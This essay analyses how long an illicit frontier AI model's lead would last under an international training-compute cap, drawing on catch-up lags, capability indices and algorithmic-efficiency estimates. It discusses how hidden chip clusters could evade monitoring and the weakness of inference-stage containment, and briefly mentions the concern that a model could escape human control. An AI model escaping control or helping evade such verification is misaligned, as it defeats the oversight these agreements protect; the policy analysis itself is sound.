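# How quickly a frontier AI model's strategic advantage decays

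## What does it mean for an illicit model's advantage to decay?

A frontier AI model is an AI system at or near the highest capability that exists at a given date. Developers train one by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations over a body of data. The resulting model is a file of learned numbers, called weights. The total number of operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations), is the model's training compute. Whoever trains the best model gains an advantage over everyone else, but it is usually brief because competitors tend to reach the same level some months later with their own models.

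Governments worried about frontier AI models might agree not to train them above some limit. A model that someone trains above that limit anyway is an illicit model. The state or group that has it is the holder, and the parties that kept to the agreement are the compliant states. How long would the model give its holder an edge big enough to matter? Keeping the model out of use for a few months might be enough if the edge would last only that long, but not if it would last for years.

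### A cap on training compute

No such agreement is in force, and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede that the political will for one is missing. Their draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is still a good example of what one could look like. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects AI much smarter than humans to be lethal if anyone builds it with current methods. Under their plan, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that ban all training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval from inspectors, and smaller runs would need none.

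The limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Grok 4, the largest known training run in its mid-2026 listing, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five hundred times the limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore limit training compute instead, and set the limit low enough to leave a margin for better algorithms.

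The coalition would enforce its rules by monitoring AI chips, because they are expensive, specialised and made by very few firms. It would find existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a declared facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip; 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.) Inspectors would check for forbidden training in those facilities using cameras, power and network measurements, and reruns of declared work. The threshold of 16 is based on how long training would take. At realistic but optimistic settings, that many H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

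Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes the same kind of cap and points out that models would keep improving even under such a cap, through better data and algorithms. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research into more efficient training.

Someone could still finish an illicit model despite these controls by training it on hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposed agreements in *How to Catch a GPU* and expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other controls do. Satellites reliably find sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. If 16 chips take two years to cross the 10^24 line, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about twelve days. Even 10,000 H100s would need about nineteen months to match Grok 4's compute.

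A violator can therefore break the cap without gaining a lead. The MIRI draft lets states keep running models that predate it, and many of those took far more than 10^24 FLOP to train. A run just over the cap would probably produce a weaker model than those states already have, unless its developers had found better methods. To get ahead, a violator needs a large site, a long time or an algorithmic discovery. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) want inspectors to catch violations "early", meaning before the violator gains any meaningful advantage. This section is about violations caught too late to prevent that advantage.

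### Once the training is over

Proposed and enacted compute caps apply to training, but once an illicit model has been trained, only inference, the running of the model, is left to control. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the existing thresholds, such as the 10^25 FLOP line in the EU's AI Act, and finds that none of them imposes obligations on inference.

Once someone holds an illicit model, the most expensive step, training, is already done. According to Epoch AI, developers commonly train a frontier model on tens of thousands of chips, while one running copy needs only a few dozen. The weights don't wear out, and the holder can copy them to another building or country, so bombing the data centre where the model was trained would not destroy a copy elsewhere.

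Using a model at scale still takes hardware, though. Epoch AI models the output of an AI system as g(T) × I, where T is training compute, I is the compute spent on running the model, and g is an increasing function. T is fixed once training ends, so output is then proportional to I, and twice as many chips do twice the work. A holder with forty chips can run perhaps one copy of a very able model, while a holder with forty thousand has something like a large organisation. Some models also perform better when they compute for longer on each request. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a technical report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that each copy then ties up more chips, so fewer copies can run at once.

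Containment, meaning measures that stop people from using, copying or further developing a finished model, can therefore have some effect, but less than controls on training. Scher and colleagues judge it much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new AI than to verify that an existing one is not doing dangerous work, which is why they want a halt before dangerous models exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that monitoring inference requires knowing about every copy of the model. The approach they find most promising is to keep the weights inside one closely watched data centre, which requires a holder who cooperates or has little choice. Ansari rates none of twenty inference-stage controls as adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself.

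A few dozen chips are enough to run one copy of the model, and Scher and colleagues think clusters of under a hundred chips may be quite difficult to find. So containment seems likelier to limit or delay large-scale use than to prevent use altogether. Delay only helps if the model's advantage shrinks in the meantime.

### Which advantage?

People use the word "advantage" for three things that behave differently over time.

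One kind of advantage is a lead over rivals' models. The holder's model writes better code or plans better operations than any model the compliant states have. Even a small lead can matter a lot in direct contests. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of algorithmic trading, where a marginally faster trader can collect most of the gains. This lead decays when rivals train models as good as the holder's.

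The holder may also have a lead over the defences of its potential targets. A hospital with an undiscovered software flaw becomes safer when somebody finds and patches the flaw, with an AI model or by other means. It does not become safer just because a friendly government owns an equally capable model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), by Jamie Bernardi and colleagues, discusses how society can reduce the harm from a capability in this way while the capability itself stays the same. The policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time available for such work an "adaptation buffer", which The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner* episode describes as running from the first demonstration of a capability until it is widely accessible. This description fits a secret illicit model badly, because if the holder demonstrates nothing, defenders may not know that their buffer has started.

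The two leads may end at different times. Rivals could match the model in six months while hospitals and power grids remain unpatched, or defenders could fix the relevant flaws before any rival catches up. In some fields, defence may not catch up at all. Pilz and colleagues name biotechnology as a field where even a superior model may not protect against an attacker using a weaker one.

The model's absolute ability does not decay. In five years the weights will be able to do whatever they can do today, and they may do more, since Scher and colleagues expect that new ways of prompting could draw much better performance out of an old model. The model's lead over rivals or defences decays because those rivals or defences improve.

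How reassuring decay is depends on the danger. A rival model of equal strength helps if the fear is that the holder will coerce its neighbours. MIRI's main concern, however, is that the model itself will escape human control, and a second model of the same kind in other hands gives no protection against that and may be a second danger. Measurements of catch-up speed are therefore relevant to the risk of coercion but hardly at all to the risk of losing control.

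### Lag, gap and catch-up time

A model's lead over rivals can be measured in more than one way. The capability gap is the difference in score between two models on the same date. The lag is how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates the lag as the time between a new model's release and the earliest date on which a leading developer's model had scored at least as high.

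Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its capability index and four months in time. If progress was steady, the best closed models had been gaining about 2 points a month.

Neither figure is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach a given level of the leader's. That catch-up time depends on the follower's speed from now on. A follower that also gains 2 points a month covers the 8 points to the leader's present level in four months, the same as the lag. At 1 point a month, it needs eight months. If it has stopped improving, it never reaches that level, though the lag measured today is still four months.

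### A lead of six months

Suppose an illicit model finishes training six months ahead of the best compliant model. Let L be this lead, measured in months of progress at the ordinary frontier pace, so L = 6 means that compliant developers working at their usual speed would need six months to build an equal model. Six is an assumption, but a plausible one, since Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts open models six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities as of October 2026.

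The catch-up pace, v, is the speed at which compliant states advance, where 1 is the ordinary frontier pace and 0 is a full pause. The holder's pace, s, is the speed at which the holder improves on its own model, measured on the same scale. In the simplest case, the holder doesn't improve its model, so s = 0. An initial lead of L months then shrinks by v months each calendar month. After t months, L − v × t remains, and the lead is gone when t = L/v. In an ordinary race, v = 1, so a six-month lead lasts 6/1 = 6 months.

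Two more quantities describe what happens during those months. The delay, d, is the number of months others keep the finished model out of effective use. The conversion time, c, is the number of months the holder must use the model to turn its lead into gains that outlast the lead. Companies do something similar when they use an early lead to lock in customers, then keep them after competitors' products become just as good. The advantage is decisive if the holder can convert it into gains that rivals cannot undo. Whether six months is long enough to do this depends on c, which cannot be determined from L and v.

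The six-month figure is sensitive to its assumptions. The ordinary pace has to be measured, and it varies with who is following and what the test measures. Compliant states bound by a compute cap would not advance at that pace. If they have paused completely, v is 0 and the lead does not shrink, though the algorithmic progress that Finke expects under a cap would raise v again. A holder whose model is good at AI research has little reason to stop advancing, and if s exceeds v, the lead grows. L/v also measures only the lead over rivals' models, while defenders may move faster or slower than v.

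## How fast are frontier models matched in an open race?

In an open race, nobody has agreed to stop, and developers release their models as they finish them. Outsiders can measure how long leads last because they know each public model's release date and can run it on the same tests as its rivals. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. To a large extent, they also compare China with the United States because, as Epoch AI notes, nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while the leading American ones are closed.

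### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

To tell when one model caught up with another, we need a scale that fits both. A single benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks) doesn't work for long, because at first it is too hard for every model, and a few years later every new model scores close to 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one number, using a method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). The idea comes from school testing. If enough pupils take both exams, an examiner can work out which is harder, and can then compare pupils who took only one or the other.

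In Epoch AI's version, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how fast the score rises with capability. Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, from benchmark scores alone, and then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

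A one-point gain on this scale raises scores more on some tests than on others. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21, and WeirdML, a set of unusual coding tasks, has a slope of 0.08. Both have a difficulty of about 145. If a model scores 50% on both, then by the formula a model 8 points above it should score about 84% on ARC-AGI but only 65% on WeirdML.

A single number for general capability makes sense only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found that they generally do, with a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks (1 would mean that the models came in the same order on every benchmark). Because the correlation is imperfect, a follower can match the leader overall and still be well behind at something in particular.

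### Reading a lag off the index

Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.6 in Epoch AI's data. Closed models first passed that score five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5.

It had not matched Gemini 3 Pro, so the catch-up time for that model is longer than five months. It did overtake GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was more than eight months old by then. Moonshot's previous model had fallen short of GPT-5 in January. Progress comes in jumps, so a lag measured this way tends to be shorter than the time it takes to match any particular model. For an illicit model, the time to match it matters more, because its lead ends when someone does.

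The average lag depends on what counts as a match. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3), and put the gap in scores at 7 points. The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1-405B matched the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

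The average lag of four months for January to May 2026 depends on a lenient rule for when an open model has matched an older closed one. Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counts the open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If the rule instead requires the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag is six months.

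Six months fits the size of the gap better. The top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months. (The steady-progress example above divides 8 points by four months, which gives 24 points a year, much faster than the actual rate.) Epoch AI likens the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

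Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have lagged American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This estimate counts two scores as equal only if they are within one point of each other, a stricter rule than the one used for the four-month average for open models. The lag is also longer because the Chinese group excludes Llama 3.1-405B, the American model that closed the gap for open models.

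### What other measurements find

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a different index, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and measures each open model's lag on the day its weights became public. Several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind on that day: 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model at the start of December 2026, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed. Unlike Raschka's release-day figures, Epoch AI's averages include this time between releases.

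SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds longer catch-up times in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). It uses a new set of benchmarks for each generation of models, on the grounds that every benchmark suits only the models of its own time. On these benchmarks, open models took 8.5 months to match o1 (OpenAI's first reasoning model), 4.8 months to match Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and six months to match GPT-5.2.

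SemiAnalysis concludes that catch-up time halves with each generation, but three generations are weak evidence of a trend. Matching GPT-5.2, which outscored Opus 4.5 on SemiAnalysis's own tests, took six months, well over half of the 8.5 months for o1-preview. The choice of tests also matters a great deal. On Raschka's index, DeepSeek-R1 had caught up with o1-preview by January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview's release. On SemiAnalysis's benchmarks, DeepSeek caught up only in May, with an updated R1, which makes the lag twice as long.

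Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from the length of tasks models can complete that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, which is in line with the other estimates. It also estimates that open models are improving faster on this measure, with task length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months. This is weak evidence that the lag will soon vanish, because Mozilla campaigns for open models and describes its calculation as simplified.

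### How long does a developer stay in first place?

Open-weight developers trail almost by definition, so their lag is a poor measure of how soon the leader loses its place to another leading developer. By a rough count from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data, OpenAI took the top score with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and held it for 103 days, until Google released Gemini 3 Pro. Google held it for 23 days, OpenAI for the next 70, and Google again for 14. OpenAI then led from 5 March 2026 until at least late May. The four completed leads lasted a median of about seven weeks.

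Some of these changes in rank were effectively ties. GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, but the 90% interval on each score is about ten points wide.

GPT-5.2 came out 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro, so OpenAI must have been well into developing it already. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic have released a frontier model every 51 days on average in the current generation, compared with every 120 days in the previous one. When releases are that close together, a rival's next model soon follows the leader's, whether or not the rival is reacting to it. The seven-week figure therefore applies to a race in which several developers of similar strength are all already building large models.

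### How much ability is a month of lag worth?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has a measure that makes a gap of months between models more concrete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task in a set, mostly software tasks. For each AI model, they then fit a curve that relates task length to the model's chance of completing the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

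*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours. At that rate, a leader m months ahead has a time horizon 2^(m/3.6) times as long as the follower's. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with the slower doubling time that Mozilla gives for closed models.

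| Lag | Leader's horizon relative to follower's, doubling every 3.6 months | Follower's horizon when the leader's is 27 hours | Same ratio, doubling every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | about 12 hours | 1.7 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | about 9 hours | 2.1 times |
| 7 months | 3.8 times | about 7 hours | 2.4 times |
| 8 months | 4.7 times | about 6 hours | 2.7 times |

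So with the assumed six-month lead, the illicit model could handle tasks about three times as long as those its best rival could manage. That is a large difference, but it may not be enough for a state to dictate terms to its neighbours.

These ratios may be too high for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the leader's and follower's real-world horizons are both shorter than their benchmark-based ones by the same factor, the ratio between them doesn't change. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than benchmark trends predict, and slower growth means a smaller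 ratio for each month of lag.

However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (uncertainty range 1.3 to 3 times). At that rate, a four-month lag at the end of 2026 could contain as much progress as an eight-month lag did in early 2025. Estimates of a lead in months of ordinary progress should therefore state the date they apply to.

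### Do followers tune their models to the tests?

A follower that trains on tasks resembling the public benchmarks will seem to catch up sooner than it has. The clearest evidence comes from a US government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026). In April 2026, it tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, two of which outsiders could not train on. By DeepSeek's own figures, the model was level with closed models about two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Using Artificial Analysis scores, yaroslavvb calculated a lag of 2.2 months for the same model, the smallest on that record.

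The difference comes from some benchmarks more than others. On a set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI is part of the US government, a competitor in the race, but it committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it could not have chosen them based on the Chinese model's results.

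The pattern was milder two months later. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the Chinese model level with GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier, while yaroslavvb puts the lag at 3.4 months. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

Open models also tend to lag further behind on tests of less familiar work. They trail by about seven months at reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, roughly the same lag as in cyber capabilities. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 may outscore Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on their own composite, but that they still prefer Fable for daily work.

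SPAR (2026), a research programme, compared 194 developer-reported scores with independent results for the same models. The developers' scores were 5 percentage points higher on average, with no significant difference between American and Chinese laboratories, so Chinese laboratories don't seem to exaggerate more than American ones. But a developer can honestly report a high score on a test it has trained for, and SPAR's comparison would not detect that.

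The followers have sometimes done very well when judged by humans, which is harder to train for than a fixed set of questions. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked first for front-end coding (building what a website's user sees) on Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. It placed ahead of both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot's own benchmark results were more modest on the whole. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) counts 12 wins over Fable 5 in 35 tests. The short lag is probably real for some kinds of work, but probably not for long, unfamiliar tasks.

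### What could rivals learn from a secret model?

Followers in the public race can learn from the leader. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead and the others work out what it did and copy it. One shortcut is distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Anyone who can buy access to a public model can collect its answers, even if the terms of service forbid it. The holder of a secret illicit model would sell no access and publish no papers, and rivals might not even know the model existed.

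The leading laboratories evidently think such information is worth protecting. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

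None of the published lags distinguishes between what followers learned from the leader and what they worked out themselves, so they could overstate how quickly a secret model's lead would decay, possibly by a lot. Distillation may also produce a shallower copy. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's weakness at difficult cyber tasks.

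Developers near the front seem to need less help. OpenAI came close to matching Anthropic's Mythos model without being able to buy access to it, because the public got no version of it until Fable came out in June 2026. Cloutier and colleagues assume that Mythos finished training in mid-February, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 a little over two months later, on 23 April. In CAISI's tests, Mythos Preview scored 80% on PortBench and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Mythos Preview led by 90% to 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, and each model scored higher on one of the two cyber tests.

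OpenAI did this with enormous resources and a model it must have begun before Mythos was finished. A follower that depends on distillation would probably have taken longer. Secrecy therefore seems to matter less when the compliant states have developers that are as strong as the holder and are still developing models.

### Models that laboratories have not released

Public lags are measured from a model's release, but its developer has had the model since training ended. GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it, and Cloutier and colleagues put the wait between Mythos and Fable at about 114 days. In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. Epoch AI lists unreleased models as one reason its four-month estimate may understate the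 true gap.

To correct for this, one adds the time the leader held its model back to the public lag and subtracts the time the follower held back its own. If the public lag is four months, the leader waited 114 days and the follower waited one month, the lag between the ends of the two training runs is nearly seven months. The follower's wait is a guess, since few developers say when training ended. This lag is the better comparison for an illicit model, because the holder's lead begins when training ends.

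Cloutier and colleagues reply that these waits are not new. GPT-4's wait was almost twice as long as the one they assume for Mythos, so a growing stock of hidden models need not explain the recent short lags. But they wrote that in August, and the Axios report suggests that the hidden part of the lead may have grown since.

Unreleased models can also reduce the holder's lead. If developers in the compliant states had strong ones when the agreement began, and could keep running them as the MIRI draft allows, an illicit model would have to beat those too. The holder might not know how good they were. An illicit model that looks six months ahead of every public model might be only two months ahead of the best one in a compliant state's data centre.

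### A defensible range

A reasonable estimate is that, in an ordinary race, trailing developers take four to eight months to match a newly released frontier model in general ability. The low end comes from lenient matching rules and mostly public benchmarks. The upper half deserves more weight because the stricter rule, the size of the ECI gap and CAISI's unpublished tests all point to six months or more. Developers of similar strength overtake each other much sooner, usually within one to three months. Counting from the end of training rather than release could add a few months to the four-to-eight-month range.

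In the terms used for the illicit model, these figures mostly measure L, the size of the leads that open up between developers. They also give some evidence about v. On every measure above, followers have stayed within a year of the leaders since early 2025 while the leaders kept advancing. The followers must therefore have moved at about the frontier's pace, so v = 1 describes them fairly well. They trained without any cap, could query the leaders' models, and benefited from better methods, which steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given level.

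## How do algorithmic efficiency gains erode the advantage?

A follower can match a leader by using as much training compute, or by finding methods that need less. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability that a given amount of compute yields, rises when researchers find better model designs, training procedures or data. If an agreement caps training compute, compliant states can't catch up by training bigger models, so they depend on algorithmic efficiency.

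Efficiency gains add up over time. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. About seven years later, a small open project called nanochat matched GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, roughly 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay revised in February 2026, suggests that cheaper hardware explains about a factor of 6 of that drop. That leaves a factor of 100 for better algorithms, software and data, which means their combined efficiency nearly doubled every year.

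### The compute needed after t years

Suppose that it takes C(0) FLOP to train a model of some fixed capability today, and that better methods divide this amount by r every year. After t years, the compute needed is

C(t) = C(0) / r^t

The model becomes trainable within a cap K when C(t) falls to K, which happens after

t = log(C(0)/K) / log(r)

An illicit model trained with 10^26 FLOP uses 100 times the compute allowed by the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, a compliant state could train an equal model within the cap after log(100)/log(r) years. That is about 4.2 years if r is 3 and two years if r is 10. For a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, like Grok 4, the waits are 5.7 and 2.7 years.

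These waits are far longer than the four to eight months that trailing developers take in an open race, where they can also train large models. In six months, the compute needed falls by a factor of only 1.7 if r is 3, and 3.2 if r is 10. So at the faster rate, a rival with a third of the illicit model's compute could match it in about six months, but a rival with a hundredth could not.

The formula assumes that r is constant over time and the same for every developer and size of training run, but both assumptions are doubtful.

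### How researchers estimate r

One way to measure algorithmic efficiency gains is to pick a level of capability, find the least training compute that anyone had used to reach it by each date, and fit a line through the results. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) does this for models released between 2023 and 2025, using scores from Artificial Analysis and compute estimates from Epoch AI. The median estimate across capability levels is a 16× reduction in compute per year, and a weighted average is almost 60×. As a check, the post compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B after seven and a half months with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a reduction of about 40× per year.

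With this method, one wasteful model can distort the line. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Compounded monthly, that would be a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million times, per year. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that its results for single capability levels ranged from barely above 1× to more than 19,000×, and blamed wasteful models such as Grok 3. Rerunning the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B lowered the weighted average from 57× to 44× and left the median at 16×. Despite the dispute, the two sides' forecasts were fairly close. MIRI forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×, and the commenter's own forecast for one benchmark level implied about 13×.

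The alternative is to fit a statistical model that separates the effect of compute from that of better methods. The best-known older figure, about 3× a year, comes from a 2024 study of this kind by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers the years 2012 to 2023 and is limited to pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Ho and his colleagues also assumed that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, now accepts that this may be a serious flaw, and that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

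*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Ho and colleagues published in December 2025, covers newer models and some post-training, meaning the improvements developers make after pretraining. It assumes that

capability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. To estimate k, the researchers compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe. They had twelve such models, from three generations of Llama, and the average k was 0.168. They then calculated b for other models and found that it rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable ones. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6×.

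That figure depends heavily on the twelve Llama models. Using only the Llama 2 models gives 4× a year, and using only the Llama 3.1 models gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50×.

Ho reviews all these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". His best guess is that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

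Controlled experiments give a much lower figure. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026, trained small models using the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found that efficiency rose by 1.57× a year. Over the whole period, better data contributed a factor of 12.0 and better model recipes a factor of 3.7. These experiments don't rely on guesses about how much compute a company used, but their largest runs took 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the MIRI cap, and they leave out post-training.

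| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain (r) | Time until a 10^26 FLOP model fits under a 10^24 cap |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale pretraining experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 10.2 years |
| Statistical model of pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3× | 4.2 years |
| Statistical model using combined benchmarks | 6× | 2.6 years |
| Ho's best guess for all training, February 2026 | 10× | 2.0 years |
| MIRI's forecast for catch-up | 20× | 1.5 years |

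The highest rates are probably too fast for states trying to match a secret model. MIRI's estimate deliberately includes distillation. In an early demonstration of that technique, DistilBERT kept 97% of the larger BERT model's ability with 3% of the training compute. Compliant states could distil their own older models, but not an illicit model they can't query. The lowest rate is probably too slow, because much recent progress has come from post-training. While research continues freely, 3× to 10× a year seems a reasonable range, so a hundredfold gap in compute would take two to four years to close.

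### Do the gains depend on scale?

A compute cap would slow efficiency gains if those gains come mainly from training larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most past gains did. They started from the 2024 estimate, which implies that pretraining became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the inventions responsible.

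The researchers first took a small modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and replaced its components with older versions one at a time. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the Transformer's predecessor, the components reduced it by 7.9×, much less than the 21.7× product of the separate gains. Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers did not test brought the total to about 76×, far below 22,000×.

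The team then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If that trend continued to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical training budget for a notable model in 2023, the LSTM would need 352 times as much.

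A second change that mattered more at larger scale came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers corrected an earlier rule for dividing compute between a bigger model and more training data. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that this raised efficiency 3.7× at the 2023 compute budget. The remaining improvements together raised it 2.6×. Including the first change, the total gain is about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

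A developer could adopt the Transformer in 2017, invent nothing afterwards, and still seem to make algorithmic progress each year relative to the LSTM, simply by training larger models. A cap on the size of training runs would end that kind of progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the effect using figures from an earlier version of the study. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but it would have doubled only about every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Almost all of that slower gain would still have come from the switch to the Transformer. At the slower rate, a hundredfold gain takes about seven years. Forethought concludes that a hard cap on training runs would work better than people had thought.

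I would not be too confident in that conclusion, though the sceptical essay on nanochat also finds that core algorithms other than the Transformer have produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018. Gundlach and colleagues trained their LSTMs with less than 10^17 FLOP, so the 352× figure depends on extending a trend across about five orders of magnitude. Their study also stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. Epoch AI points out that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute, an improvement that better data explains more easily than scale does.

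Better data may even help small projects more than large ones. The Dwarkesh Podcast researchers suggest that a small model has little room for bad text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. A hidden project might therefore gain less than a leading company from new model designs but just as much from better data. A run of 10^24 FLOP is small by 2026 standards, but it is about 75 times the 2023 budget that Gundlach and colleagues used, so anyone training at that scale already gets most of the Transformer's benefit.

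### What happens to r if the agreement restricts research?

Without the MIRI draft's ban on research, its cap would gradually become less effective. Scher and colleagues calculate that if algorithmic efficiency improves 3× a year, the smallest chip cluster that inspectors must monitor shrinks to a third of its size each year. The draft's limit of 16 H100s outside declared facilities would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. They also worry about sudden jumps, since by one estimate the Transformer alone produced a 7.2× gain, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

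Capping researchers' compute would not stop algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. Researchers limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, could still have developed about half of them. A quarter needed almost no training compute, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that even the strictest hardware controls would not stop language models from improving.

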